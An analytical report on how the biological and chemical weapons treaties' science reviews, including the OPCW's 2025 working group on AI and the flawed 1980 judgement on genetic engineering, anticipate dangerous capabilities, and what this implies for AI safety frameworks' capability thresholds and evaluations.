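# How arms control science reviews anticipate dangerous capabilities, and what their record implies for AI safety frameworks

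## The treaties, their science reviews and AI safety frameworks

Two treaties ban biological and chemical weapons altogether: the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. About every five years, the members of each treaty hold a Review Conference, where they must examine recent research as well as how the treaty is working. To inform this meeting, independent experts or government officials write a science review, in which they look for discoveries that could make a banned weapon easier to build or harder to control, and for those that could improve detection, treatment and protection.

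The timing of these reviews matters because safeguards take time to build. To identify a poison, a laboratory needs a working method and reference data, both prepared before the sample arrives. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the chemical treaty, and the Scientific Advisory Board is its panel of independent scientists. The Board's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012) describes the OPCW's network of 22 approved laboratories as very costly to establish and equally costly to maintain. At that time, the OPCW had not yet called on any of them for an actual off-site analysis. Even with this network, inspectors in the field could not test for toxic chemicals outside the treaty's lists, which the Board considered a weakness in detecting any return of chemical weapons. The Board also advised the OPCW's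 staff to start collecting reference data on incapacitating chemicals, most of which act on the brain, in case an investigation ever needed them.

A warning has to come early enough for the safeguard to be ready before the danger arrives. Developers of AI models face the same problem when they try to decide in advance which model capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Treaty reviewers have worked on this problem since 1980, and their written records show what they foresaw and what they missed.

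### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapon. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological…* (2025) reports 189 member states and four others that have signed but not ratified the treaty.

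Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins (poisons of biological origin) unless both the type and the quantity are justified for preventing disease, protection or other peaceful purposes. Under this condition, called the general purpose criterion, the ban covers any agent held for a hostile purpose, whether or not it is on a list. Members must also destroy existing stocks or convert them to peaceful use, refuse to help anyone else acquire such weapons, and enforce the ban at home. Article I does not mention using the weapons, but members declared at the 1996 Review Conference that use would also violate the treaty, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction.

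No international organisation oversees these promises. The 2006 Review Conference created the Implementation Support Unit, which is based in the Geneva branch of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and funded by the treaty's members. Its staff, which the 2022 conference increased from three to four, run the meetings, collect members' paperwork and encourage other states to join. The treaty has no routine inspections. Members are instead expected to submit annual reports on subjects such as research laboratories, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes, but many do not. As of September 2025, the record for a single year was 113 reports, from about 60% of the membership. A state that suspects another of cheating can consult it directly or ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

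### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Negotiators finished the chemical treaty in 1992, 21 years after the biological one. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, an essay on how the treaty got its science board, describes how states had become ready to accept inspectors by then. The Cold War was over, a 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had opened the way to on-site inspection, and chemical weapons had been widely used against soldiers and civilians in the Iran-Iraq War.

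Members may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they possess. A general purpose criterion sets the scope here too: a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. The treaty also has three schedules, which list chemicals and chemical families subject to declaration and inspection. It has 193 member states, according to an OPCW count reprinted in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of…* (2025) lists the four states that have not joined: Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which have not signed, and Israel, which has signed but not ratified.

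Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention belongs to the OPCW, which is based in The Hague. The convention's *Article VIII* gives the OPCW three organs. The Conference of the States Parties, in which each member has one vote, normally meets once a year. An Executive Council of 41 members supervises the OPCW's work between sessions. The Technical Secretariat, which is led by a Director-General and includes the inspectorate, carries out that work.

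By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons and 4,891 at industrial sites, in more than 80 countries. Member states had by then destroyed all 72,304 tons of the chemical weapons they had declared. That total excludes any weapons they did not declare, and the OPCW was never able to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. It documented many chemical attacks after Syria joined in 2013 and attributed some of them to the Syrian armed forces. Any member may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but none ever has.

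### The duty to review science

Article XII of the biological treaty, reproduced in UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, called for a conference five years after entry into force to review how the treaty was operating. That review had to "take into account any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". Article VIII of the chemical treaty puts almost the same duty on its Review Conferences. Neither clause sets a method, a standard of evidence or a consequence if the reviewers find something alarming. The duty is broad, though. *Relevant Scientific and Technological Developments for the First CWC Review Conference* (Pearson, 2002) pointed out that neither treaty limits it to a particular article, so members should ask what new science means for every part of the treaty, not just the basic ban.

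Article XII of the biological treaty provided for only one Review Conference, so the members have had to agree on each later one. According to a United Nations document on the conferences, they decided in 1980 to hold the second no earlier than 1985 and no later than 1990. The chemical treaty, by contrast, requires a conference within a year after the fifth and tenth anniversaries of its entry into force, then one every five years unless the members decide otherwise. The first began on 28 April 2003, almost at the end of the year allowed.

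UNODA lists the biological treaty's review conferences up to 2016, and its *BWC Meetings* adds the ninth. For the chemical treaty, the website CBW Events has daily reports from the 2008, 2013 and 2018 conferences, and OPCW (2022) gives May 2023 as the date of the fifth.

| Review Conference | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1980 | 2003 |
| Second | 1986 | 2008 |
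| Third | 1991 | 2013 |
| Fourth | 1996 | 2018 |
| Fifth | 2001–2002 | 2023 |
| Sixth | 2006 | |
| Seventh | 2011 | |
| Eighth | 2016 | |
| Ninth | 2022 | |
| Tenth | due by 2027 | |

The fifth biological conference has two years against it because delegates broke off in December 2001 and did not resume until November 2002.

At the biological conferences, member states have taken science into account largely by agreeing on a paragraph about it. Pearson compared the successive versions. In 1980 the members stated in a single sentence that the ban had proved broad enough to cover recent developments. In 1986 they spoke of "apprehensions" about microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology, and reaffirmed that the ban applied to all such work. By 1996 they had added molecular biology and anything that might result from genome studies. These declarations are useful because they make it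 hard for a government to argue later that a novel organism falls outside the treaty, but they do not rank the dangers or estimate how soon any of them might arrive.

### A standing board and a support unit of four

The chemical treaty has a further clause with no counterpart in the biological one. Its Conference must review scientific developments that could affect the treaty's operation and direct the Director-General to establish the Scientific Advisory Board. The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004) contains the Board's current terms of reference. The Director-General appoints 25 members from a list of government nominees, after consulting the governments. The members come from universities, research institutes, chemical companies and defence organisations, and serve as individuals for up to two consecutive three-year terms. They report on relevant science, assess methods of verification,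 advise on proposed changes to the schedules and, when the Conference asks, prepare advice for a Review Conference. The Board meets at least once a year. If a subject needs more work, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group, in which a few experts chaired by a Board member study that subject for a fixed period. One such group was studying the convergence of chemistry and biology when the Board wrote its 2012 report.

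The Board can only advise the Director-General and the member states, who decide whether to act. The states were wary of it from the start. France first proposed a scientific council in 1987. According to The Trench, negotiators got the idea into the treaty by deliberately leaving it vague how responsibilities would be divided between the Board, the Director-General and the governments. That vagueness later caused difficulty, and a preparatory commission worked from 1993 to 1997 without agreeing on terms of reference. Because the treaty required a board, the member states could not drop the matter, and they adopted terms in December 1997. They budgeted for one meeting a year and stipulated that any others must cost the OPCW nothing. The Board held its first session in September 1998. Its report to the first Review Conference is dated 23 April 2003, five days before the conference was due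 to open, which left delegates little time to absorb it. Its report for the third conference came more than five months ahead.

Nothing similar exists on the biological side. A draft protocol would have created an inspection body for biological weapons, but it left the decision on a scientific board for later, and the negotiations failed in 2001. The conferences have therefore relied heavily on papers that governments chose to write. The list of documents in Pearson, in *The Fifth BTWC Review Conference*, shows papers from seven governments for the 1996 conference, those of Cuba, Finland, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members are still negotiating over a permanent science mechanism, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The chemical side's resources are also modest, with 25 part-time experts and one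 funded meeting a year to cover the whole of chemistry. But those experts are a known group with a duty to report, and they have someone to report a warning to between Review Conferences.

### What developers of AI models have to decide

An AI safety framework is an AI developer's published policy linking the capabilities of its models to the safeguards it requires. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give an untrained person serious help towards a biological weapon. A capability evaluation is a test or study that estimates whether a model has reached a threshold. Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with working without it. A developer has to choose which dangers to look for, because an evaluation for one may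 provide no information about another. It also has to choose how often to look, because a model can cross a threshold between evaluations, for instance after further training or when it gains access to new tools. Treaty reviewers make the same two choices about fields of science. Their job is harder in one respect, because a developer can test its own model, while a reviewer must often infer what a weapons programme could do from research that other people published for other reasons.

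### Errors and delays

A miss is a danger that a review overlooked, played down or declined to assess, and that proved real. A false alarm is a predicted danger that did not appear in the period forecast. The definition includes a period because no later evidence can disprove a warning that something may happen "in future". A miss can leave people without detectors, treatments or rules when they need them. A false alarm wastes money and attention, may burden legitimate research, and can make people more likely to ignore the next warning. Horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later, is meant to reduce misses, but a wider search will also find more developments that never become important.

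The delay in responding to a new danger depends on the review interval, which is the time between scheduled reviews, and the response lag, which is the time between recognising a danger and having a countermeasure in force. Suppose reviews take place every five years, nobody looks for dangers in between, and a countermeasure takes three years to agree and put in place. A danger that emerges just after a review then goes unanswered for almost eight years. If dangers are equally likely to emerge at any point in the interval, the average delay is five and a half years, made up of two and a half years of waiting for the next review and three years of response lag. Holding reviews twice as often would cut that average by fifteen months but would not shorten the response lag.

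## How reviewers gather and weigh evidence

The Scientific Advisory Board spends several years preparing for each Review Conference. Its members hear speakers, run workshops and read published research, then condense what they learn into one report. Nearly everything they know about a new danger comes from work that other scientists chose to publish or present, so they know much less about secret research than about open research.

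### How the Board works

The Board has 25 members, nominated by governments, and its makeup changes during a review cycle. Four members joined in January 2025 and seven were due to leave at the end of that year, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025). A member who serves only one three-year term will miss part of the five-year cycle.

Who sets the questions depends on the task. For a Review Conference report, the treaty requires only that the report cover relevant developments, and the Board chooses the subjects. In April 2025, members discussed their report for the sixth conference and proposed seven preparatory workshops, on subjects that included cheap detectors, chemicals that act on the central nervous system, and the diagnosis of poisoning by biological toxins. Between conferences, the Director-General can ask the Board specific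 questions. Past questions have covered the treatment of victims, the storage of samples, riot control agents and new types of nerve agent. A temporary working group receives written terms of reference, and the Director-General can add questions during its work.

A regular session lasts a few days. In April 2025 the Board met for four days, heard ten outside speakers on subjects such as decontamination and finding chemicals with drones, and took reports from OPCW staff and the chairs of two temporary working groups. Volunteers drafted the session's report, and the full Board adopted it on the last day. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working…* (2025) lists the next regular session for 5–8 May 2026, thirteen months later.

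For its 2023 report, the Board drew on its four earlier reports, nine regular sessions, five temporary working groups and two workshops funded by the European Union. It also used its answers to Directors-General, scientific conferences, research papers, patents and its members' own knowledge. The OPCW counted 21 meetings and workshops behind the report, with 227 presentations and briefings and a combined 546 participants from 50 states, about a quarter of the treaty's membership. The meetings averaged about 11 presentations and 26 participants, hardly more people than the Board itself has. The participant total may count people more than once if they attended several meetings.

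The Board put its detailed analysis in an annex and, after each recommendation, named the annex sections that supported it. It removed all references to scientific literature from the public version "for clarity", so an outside chemist who doubts a finding cannot look up the paper behind it. Member states can ask for a copy with the references.

The Director-General then writes a formal response. His response to the 2023 report has the same date as the report, 22 February, so governments had both documents almost twelve weeks before the conference opened on 15 May. He also responds to the reports of ordinary sessions. In his reply to the April 2025 session, which OPCW (2025) published that June, he wrote that emerging technologies need "close and continuous examination". Such replies do not guarantee action. In April 2025 the Board was still repeating the first recommendation made two years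 earlier by a working group on biological toxins.

The Board draws on so many speakers and papers that it will probably notice a technique spreading through universities and industry. It is much less likely to find one that a weapons programme has kept secret. In 2023 members contrasted the wealth of information on AI and 3D printing with the "paucity" of information on the nerve agents that states had recently added to the schedules. They asked governments to share what they knew about detecting these chemicals, protecting people from them and treating those exposed.

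### The temporary working group on AI

The Board's 2018 report had included a section on big data, informatics and AI. In April 2024 the Director-General invited ten outside experts to discuss it, and that July he announced a temporary working group. The group started on 1 January 2025. Because the field was changing so quickly, it had one year, half the time given to a parallel group on chemical forensics.

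The OPCW group had 15 members from 14 countries, three from the Board and 12 from outside it. Its final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists university scientists, an Austrian army officer who works on chemical defence, and employees of Google DeepMind and Chemical.AI, which makes software for planning chemical synthesis. The chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, worked for the consultancy Accenture. People from industry know what the tools can do, but some of these members worked for firms that make the kind of product the group had to assess.

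The terms of reference named six technical areas: planning chemical synthesis, automating production or running it remotely, handling data, predicting chemical properties, combining sensor readings, and using simulation for training. In each area, members had to identify what had newly become possible, which obstacles remained, and what outside factors might speed or slow adoption. Six further questions covered signs of misuse, applications the OPCW could already use, changes in the chemical industry, effects on verification, existing safeguards, and how the OPCW could promote responsible use. No question covered how much AI had raised the chance of a chemical attack, or what level of capability should prompt the OPCW to respond.

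The group met in The Hague in April, in Shanghai in June and in The Hague again in September. Members also held regular video calls from March to November to keep up with the field. They heard 26 presentations: three from OPCW staff, 13 from invited experts and 10 from the group's own members. Six of the invited speakers worked for companies, including Google DeepMind, IBM and NVIDIA. No member or speaker came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, although the report mentions its research.

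Four subgroups divided up the technical areas, and the whole group then adopted every finding by consensus. Consensus gives the findings some weight, since people from 14 countries accepted them, but it also favours statements that nobody objects to. The report records no dissent, and its findings on synthesis and automated laboratories include no probabilities.

The OPCW published the 120-page report in March 2026. Eight of its 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI and its staff's skills. One is to build a system for reading the declarations that about 90 states submit. Nearly a third of these declarations use non-standard formats, including handwriting. The recommendations are balanced this way because the terms of reference covered opportunities as well as risks. As a result, misuse received only part of a one-year effort.

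### Synthesis planning and automated laboratories

Making a chemical weapon has always taken more than knowing which chemical to make. The group pointed out that ingredients and equipment are hard to obtain, and that the work takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill chemists build up by troubleshooting reactions and scaling them up. Software now helps with planning by working backwards from a target molecule to simpler starting materials, a process called retrosynthesis, and proposing a series of reactions and conditions. The group concluded that these tools can make planning technically easier and faster.

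Planning software alone does not provide ingredients, equipment or practical skill, but the group was concerned that automated laboratories might provide some of these. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site do the physical work. In a self-driving laboratory, software also reads the results and chooses the next experiment. Members found that both were still most common in advanced research, but that commercial suppliers were making them easier to operate and to use remotely. They cited a RAND paper by Jeffrey Lee and colleagues (2025), who identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. Public information on the total number was scarce.

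Authorities have traditionally watched for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment. A cloud laboratory's customer may never handle either, so the group expected this monitoring to provide only partial information. It suggested also looking for warning signs in digital records, such as requests for highly toxic chemicals with no legitimate purpose, repeated high-risk queries, and attempts to hide a user's identity. It recommended that the OPCW compile these signs into a list of indicators for national authorities.

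The plan's weakness is that software vendors and laboratory operators hold the records, and the OPCW has no mandate to regulate them. Some vendors do little or nothing to check their users' identities. The group therefore asked the OPCW's staff to keep an up-to-date list of vendors, approach them and encourage better controls. This would not cover open-source tools that run on a user's own computer, where no vendor can see the queries.

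It is less clear how well these technologies already work together. In April 2025, Müller-Buschbaum told a Board member who had asked a question that language models can generate synthesis routes and that robots can then carry them out. According to the OPCW record of the session, this demonstrated that the whole process could run "without human intervention". The final report is more cautious, stating that combining the tools can "in principle" support the design and synthesis of complex molecules without the user handling materials. The group did no experiment to determine which description was more accurate.

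Its strongest claim about present ability is that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, could already coordinate several stages of design, evaluation and optimisation by themselves. This may well have been true, but the paragraph is one of the few technical ones in the section that cite no source.

The terms of reference also asked which obstacles were likely to remain difficult or impossible to overcome. The group answered in detail for virtual-reality training, with a table of 11 limitations ranging from motion sickness to overconfidence, but said much less about obstacles in synthesis planning. For self-driving laboratories, it cited a review whose authors thought that cost, intellectual property, safety and security made the technology's long-term course hard to predict. A government judging how urgent the danger is would learn what the tools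 can help with, but not much about where they fail.

### A near-term assessment

The group concentrated on the near future. Its terms of reference specified "expected near-term progress" but not a number of years, and members focused on developments of direct relevance to the OPCW "rather than on speculative or long-term technological possibilities". This makes false alarms less likely, because it is easier to be right about products that already exist than about ones that may exist in ten years. However, it leaves more distant dangers for the next group to examine.

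Members acknowledged that their work would date quickly. They concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient", and their first recommendation was that the OPCW keep monitoring AI. They suggested regular assessments by staff, meetings of experts, focus groups within the Board, or some combination of these. But they did not choose between the options, say how often assessments should take place, or name an event that should trigger a new one. Under the terms of reference, the Board and the Director-General would decide whether the group should continue.

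### Testing and thresholds

The working group's OPCW report relies on the presentations, members' expertise and published work, cited in 143 footnotes. The group did not test any AI system's ability to help someone make a chemical weapon, and it set no capability threshold. Members described other hands-on experience, such as trying out a respirator fitted with a virtual-reality headset and using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to help draft the report.

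Without a test, the group could describe how AI might help a would-be poisoner but not how much. The report therefore gives no estimate of uplift in 2025 and does not rank the tools by the uplift they provided.

Some of the studies the group cited do contain measurements. Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022) altered a commercial drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity. This showed how easily someone could misuse such a model, but a prediction is not evidence that anyone could make the molecule or use it as a weapon. Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues (2018) used software to predict the results of nine kinds of animal toxicity test. The software's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic chemicals, averaged 87%, while the reproducibility of the animal tests averaged 81%. These were standard safety tests, and software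 may do worse on unfamiliar nerve agents because it has few published data to learn from.

The group came closest to the idea of a threshold when it discussed a proposal by Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues (2025) for developers to run "red-flag" tests to find biological AI models that could significantly assist with the most harmful kinds of misuse. Members suggested that vendors of chemical software might do something similar before releasing a model, but did not specify which tasks the tests should include or what result should prevent a release.

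*Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation by Hotchkiss and Mousannif, the Board's secretary and the group's vice-chair, partly explains this. It described the assessment as purely scientific and "policy-neutral", with political considerations left to the Director-General and member states. A threshold that obliges someone to act is a policy decision, but what a model can do is a scientific question. The group could have investigated that question without telling governments how to respond, but its terms of reference did not require this.

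The group's use of AI in its own work had mixed results. Members said it sped up drafting and improved organisation, and that human experts reviewed the output at every stage. But the glossary, which they also prepared with AI assistance, defines a large language model as a program that uses "knowledge bases and inference rules". That describes an expert system, an older kind of AI that works quite differently. It is a surprising mistake for 15 specialists to miss in a report on AI, though it does not undermine the findings on chemistry.

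### Papers written by governments

The biological treaty has no such board, and governments write the science papers themselves. The treaty's depositaries (the governments that keep its official records) were the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union. They wrote one paper together for the 1980 conference and separate papers in 1986, and several other members joined them in 1991.

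For the 1996 conference, organisers invited any member to submit information on new developments, their applications and their relevance to the treaty. Governments interpreted this request in very different ways. The secretariat collected the replies in the BWC Fourth Review Conference's *Background Paper on New Scientific and Technological Developments Relevant to the Convention* (1996), dated 30 October, less than four weeks before delegates met.

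Cuba and Finland both treated the request as a question about their own laboratories. Cuba listed what its institutes had achieved over 25 years, including vaccines, diagnostic tests, pest-resistant crops and "natural pick-me-ups for human use", and did not discuss weapons. Finland replied in one sentence that it had made no relevant developments.

Switzerland and the United Kingdom examined scientific developments worldwide and their implications for weapons. Switzerland argued that methods for copying and analysing DNA had become simple enough for less experienced scientists to use, and that faster production of toxins reduced the need to store them. It concluded that the treaty needed an effective verification system. The United Kingdom reviewed progress since the previous conference and weighed the potential for misuse against improvements in defence. It judged that anyone who chose a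 high-tech route to biological weapons now had markedly more options than five years earlier.

The best of these papers can contain knowledge that a panel could not get from the open literature. The British paper, for example, described recent work on identifying viruses at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. Scientists in a strong defence research programme may also recognise a military use that a university scientist would miss.

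The method is far less reliable at showing that relevant work is absent. Finland's reply could mean that its scientists had done nothing relevant, or that an official had read the question narrowly. Most members sent nothing. A government with a secret weapons programme has a strong reason to leave out its most relevant science. Nobody was responsible for checking the papers or resolving differences between them, so delegates had to interpret the collection of national views themselves.

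### A rehearsal in Trieste

Scientists tried out an alternative in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, invited 38 experts from 32 countries to act as a scientific advisory body for the biological treaty. Another 20 people observed online. The subject was AI, so the exercise can be roughly compared with the OPCW's working group.

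The exercise followed a two-stage "hybrid" design that member states were considering. A meeting open to experts from every member state first gathers information, and a smaller body then examines it more closely. An online meeting in November 2023 stood in for the open stage and was meant to narrow the questions for Trieste. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* reports that participants heard three briefings, on AI and the treaty, uses of AI in South Africa, and the abilities and limits of AI tools for biology. They then split into two groups, each of which discussed how AI could help and harm international cooperation and security.

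They wrote and agreed on a report in two days. They identified AI-assisted protein design as immediately relevant to the treaty, because people could use tools meant for designing medicines to design toxins. They thought a temporary working group should study the matter further and member states would benefit from a short guide to AI and its uses in biology. They also stressed that someone with a laboratory, equipment and technical skill must still turn AI's digital designs into a physical substance. No one had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI.

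The Trieste participants were more sceptical than the OPCW's later working group that automation reduces the need for skill. The working group cited research on how automation may "deskill" complex tasks and open them to more people. The Trieste participants observed that robots need people with engineering and programming skills to keep them running, so automation "reskills" some scientists. If they were right, anyone running an automated laboratory would be replacing one scarce kind of expertise with another, but a customer of a cloud laboratory would not need the new expertise because the provider employs the engineers. Neither group had data on how often inexperienced users succeed with such equipment.

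A discussion of this kind can quickly show which subjects worry experts from different regions and where they disagree, but it cannot establish how likely a danger is. The report lists many things that AI "can" or "may" do, with little indication of which are probable, and some of them conflict. One group thought that AI could narrow gaps between rich and poor countries, but elsewhere the report says it could widen them. According to the report, this conflict arose because the more hopeful discussion left out the cost of adopting and maintaining the tools. The two-stage design narrowed the subject less than its organisers had intended, since the discussions in Trieste raised many of the same issues as the November meeting.

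The organisers judged the exercise a success, both as a test of how to convene an advisory body and as a simulation of its discussions. A real body would face a harder task. Both meetings were by invitation only, and participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to a speaker. They did not try to agree on recommendations, and no government had to accept the result. Diplomats were still negotiating over science review, among other subjects, at their August 2026 meeting, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

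## The 1980 judgement that genetic engineering offered little military advantage

A government that helps write a science review may have something to hide. The clearest case is the first Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, in March 1980, when the Soviet Union helped write a reassuring paper about genetic engineering while running a secret weapons programme that relied on it. Historians now know enough about the programme to test the paper's predictions.

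### The joint paper

*Preparing for the BTWC Sixth Review Conference in 2006* (Pearson and Sims, 2005) reports that in July 1979 a preparatory committee asked the three depositary governments (the Soviet Union, the United States and the United Kingdom) for a background paper on new science. The committee also invited the other members to send their own views and to comment on the paper. Experts from the three governments wrote it. *Biocontrol Agents and Plant Inoculants* (Whitby, 2005) states that they considered only major developments directly relevant to the treaty. They covered recombinant DNA, newly discovered infectious diseases, the chemical synthesis of toxins, industrial fermentation and the use of microbes to control pests.

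Recombinant DNA techniques, the basis of genetic engineering, let scientists combine genetic material from different organisms. The experts wrote that developing "fundamentally new agents or toxins" would be "a problem of insurmountable complexity" for the foreseeable future. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a network of non-governmental groups, quotes this passage in its *BioWeapons Report 2004*. The experts accepted that the techniques could help someone modify known microbes for warfare, but they thought the results were unlikely to be enough better than natural agents to provide "compelling new motives for illegal production or military use in the foreseeable ...".

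The experts also doubted that there was any technical reason to regard Marburg, Ebola or Lassa fever as a new biological warfare threat. They thought the growth of industrial fermentation, in which companies use microbes to make products in bulk, changed little. Overall, they found that the developments they had examined were "directed to peaceful purposes" and did not appear to "alter substantially capabilities or incentives" for making biological weapons.

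The experts' reasoning about pest control was weak. Several countries were already spraying crops and forests with microbes that kill insects, and the experts observed that "in some basic respects the whole sequence resembles biological warfare". They then wrote that the peaceful potential appeared to outweigh the risk. That may be a good reason to let farmers keep using microbes, but it is irrelevant to whether the same knowledge would help a weapons programme.

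### Sweden's doubts and the conference's conclusion

Sweden was less confident. It warned that scientists could use the new techniques to change existing agents, for example to help them survive in different environments, and added that "it cannot be excluded" that someone could construct new agents. *Development of the BTWC* (2024), a University of Bradford lecture on the treaty's history, quotes the Swedish submission.

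Sweden and the three governments both accepted that genetic engineering could alter known agents, but only Sweden thought it could possibly produce new ones. The three governments considered that out of reach. Their joint paper also included a prediction about what states would want, which went beyond Sweden's warning about what scientists might be able to do.

Delegates had little time to compare the two. The UN's *Views of States Parties on new scientific and technological developments* (1980), the secretariat's collection of members' submissions, is four pages long and dated 29 February, three days before the conference opened. On 19 March, a British minister told Parliament that the conference was considering the joint paper, including its discussion of genetic engineering, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of debates. Two days later, delegates adopted by consensus a Final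 Declaration stating that the ban had proved broad enough to cover recent developments.

This was legally correct, because the general purpose criterion also covers modified microbes. But it did not answer Sweden's concern, because a weapon can become easier to make even if it stays illegal.

### The British correction of 1986

British officials revised the earlier judgement in their separate paper for the 1986 conference. They recalled the 1980 paper's doubts about the military advantages of modified agents, but wrote that rapid progress in peaceful research now indicated "greater potential than was perhaps evident at the time".

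They also found a gap in the 1980 work on toxins, which had considered only chemical synthesis. By 1986 British officials thought that genetically engineered microbes offered much greater opportunities to produce toxins in militarily useful quantities. The joint paper had separate sections on recombinant DNA and toxins, but the experts had not asked whether someone could use recombinant DNA to make toxins. They could have asked this without foreseeing the pace of research, since the paper already covered both subjects.

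Sweden's 1986 paper strongly supported the British points. In the Final Declaration that year, members confirmed that the ban covered toxins from microbes, animals and plants, as well as synthetic versions (reproduced in Pearson (2001), *New Scientific and Technological Developments of Relevance to the Fifth Review Conference*). American officials had also changed their minds by 1991, when they wrote that confidence in technical obstacles to biological weapons "has eroded" (quoted by BWPP). In 2001, British officials asked whether five years was too long to wait between assessments.

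Some of the 1980 paper needed little correction. Whitby quotes the British finding that growth in microbial pest control since 1980 had "not been spectacular", except possibly in Eastern Europe.

British officials attributed the 1980 error to the speed of civilian research. That speed can explain why the experts underestimated what genetic engineering would be able to do, but not why they misjudged whether a state would want to use it for weapons, because one of their three governments had decided to do so years earlier.

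### The Soviet programme

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says the Communist Party leadership approved it at the very end of 1971, a little over three months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty. By the first Review Conference, the programme had been growing for about eight years and had violated the treaty for the last five, since it entered into force.

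The Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran some, and others belonged to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian only in name. Leitenberg reports that at least seven or eight plants were held in reserve for a major war and could together have produced thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme.

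Its scientists used the new genetics to try to make microbes hardier, more virulent or resistant to antibiotics, qualities that Soviet and American weapons researchers had long sought by older methods. They had some success. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* lists genetically altered, antibiotic-resistant pathogens among the programme's capabilities.

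Zilinskas reconstructed the reasons for the decision from interviews, memoirs and press reports, because the official documents remain secret. In the late 1960s the older weapons programme was achieving little, and according to one former weapons scientist, the military considered closing it. Soviet biology as a whole was weak because the state had suppressed genetics for decades. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with excellent political connections, wanted to close the gap with the West and saw that the military could pay for it. Colleagues credited him with the remark that party leaders would not fund ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed regarded Ovchinnikov as the programme's most influential advocate. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the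 older programme, took up the idea.

Ovchinnikov could also argue that the Americans were probably doing the same. President Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969, but KGB briefers told Soviet weapons scientists that it was continuing in secret. Until mid-1971, American agencies had fed Soviet intelligence the same false story through a double agent. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that this deception did not affect the Soviet decision.

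### Sources of the error

The technical forecast held up better than the rest of the paper. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. Soviet scientists had also made altered strains after almost two decades of generous funding, but Leitenberg reports that the stockpiles still contained only genetically unmodified bacteria and viruses. The experts did not say how long "the foreseeable future" was, so it is hard to know when their forecast expired. If they meant ten years, they were roughly right that natural agents would remain standard. The claim about "insurmountable complexity" did not last long. By the mid-1990s the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, thought that biotechnology and genetic manipulation had made it possible to produce many new agents.

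The judgement about motive was wrong when the experts made it. They asked whether modified agents would be good enough to give a state a compelling new reason to make illegal weapons. That question makes sense for a country with no weapons programme, but a country that already has one needs much less reason, because it has the laboratories and staff and even a modest improvement may be worth pursuing.

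Soviet leaders made their decision before there was proof of any improvement. Aleksandr Baev, a prominent Soviet biologist, dated the start of the recombinant DNA era to experiments in 1972 and 1973, which took place after that decision. According to Zilinskas, the leaders acted because they had hopes for the technology and feared the United States, and because a scientist campaigned for funds. The experts could not have learned any of this by comparing modified microbes with natural ones.

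It is unclear how far the Soviet co-authors were to blame. Soviet officials guarded the biological programme even more closely than the nuclear one, because it was about to become illegal, and Zilinskas thinks it highly likely that only a few people on the General Staff knew of the plans. The Soviet experts who worked on the joint paper may have believed what it said. Their government's secrecy would have damaged the review in any case, since they either did not know about the programme or had to keep quiet about it. Soviet dishonesty also cannot be the whole explanation, because British and American experts agreed to the same text.

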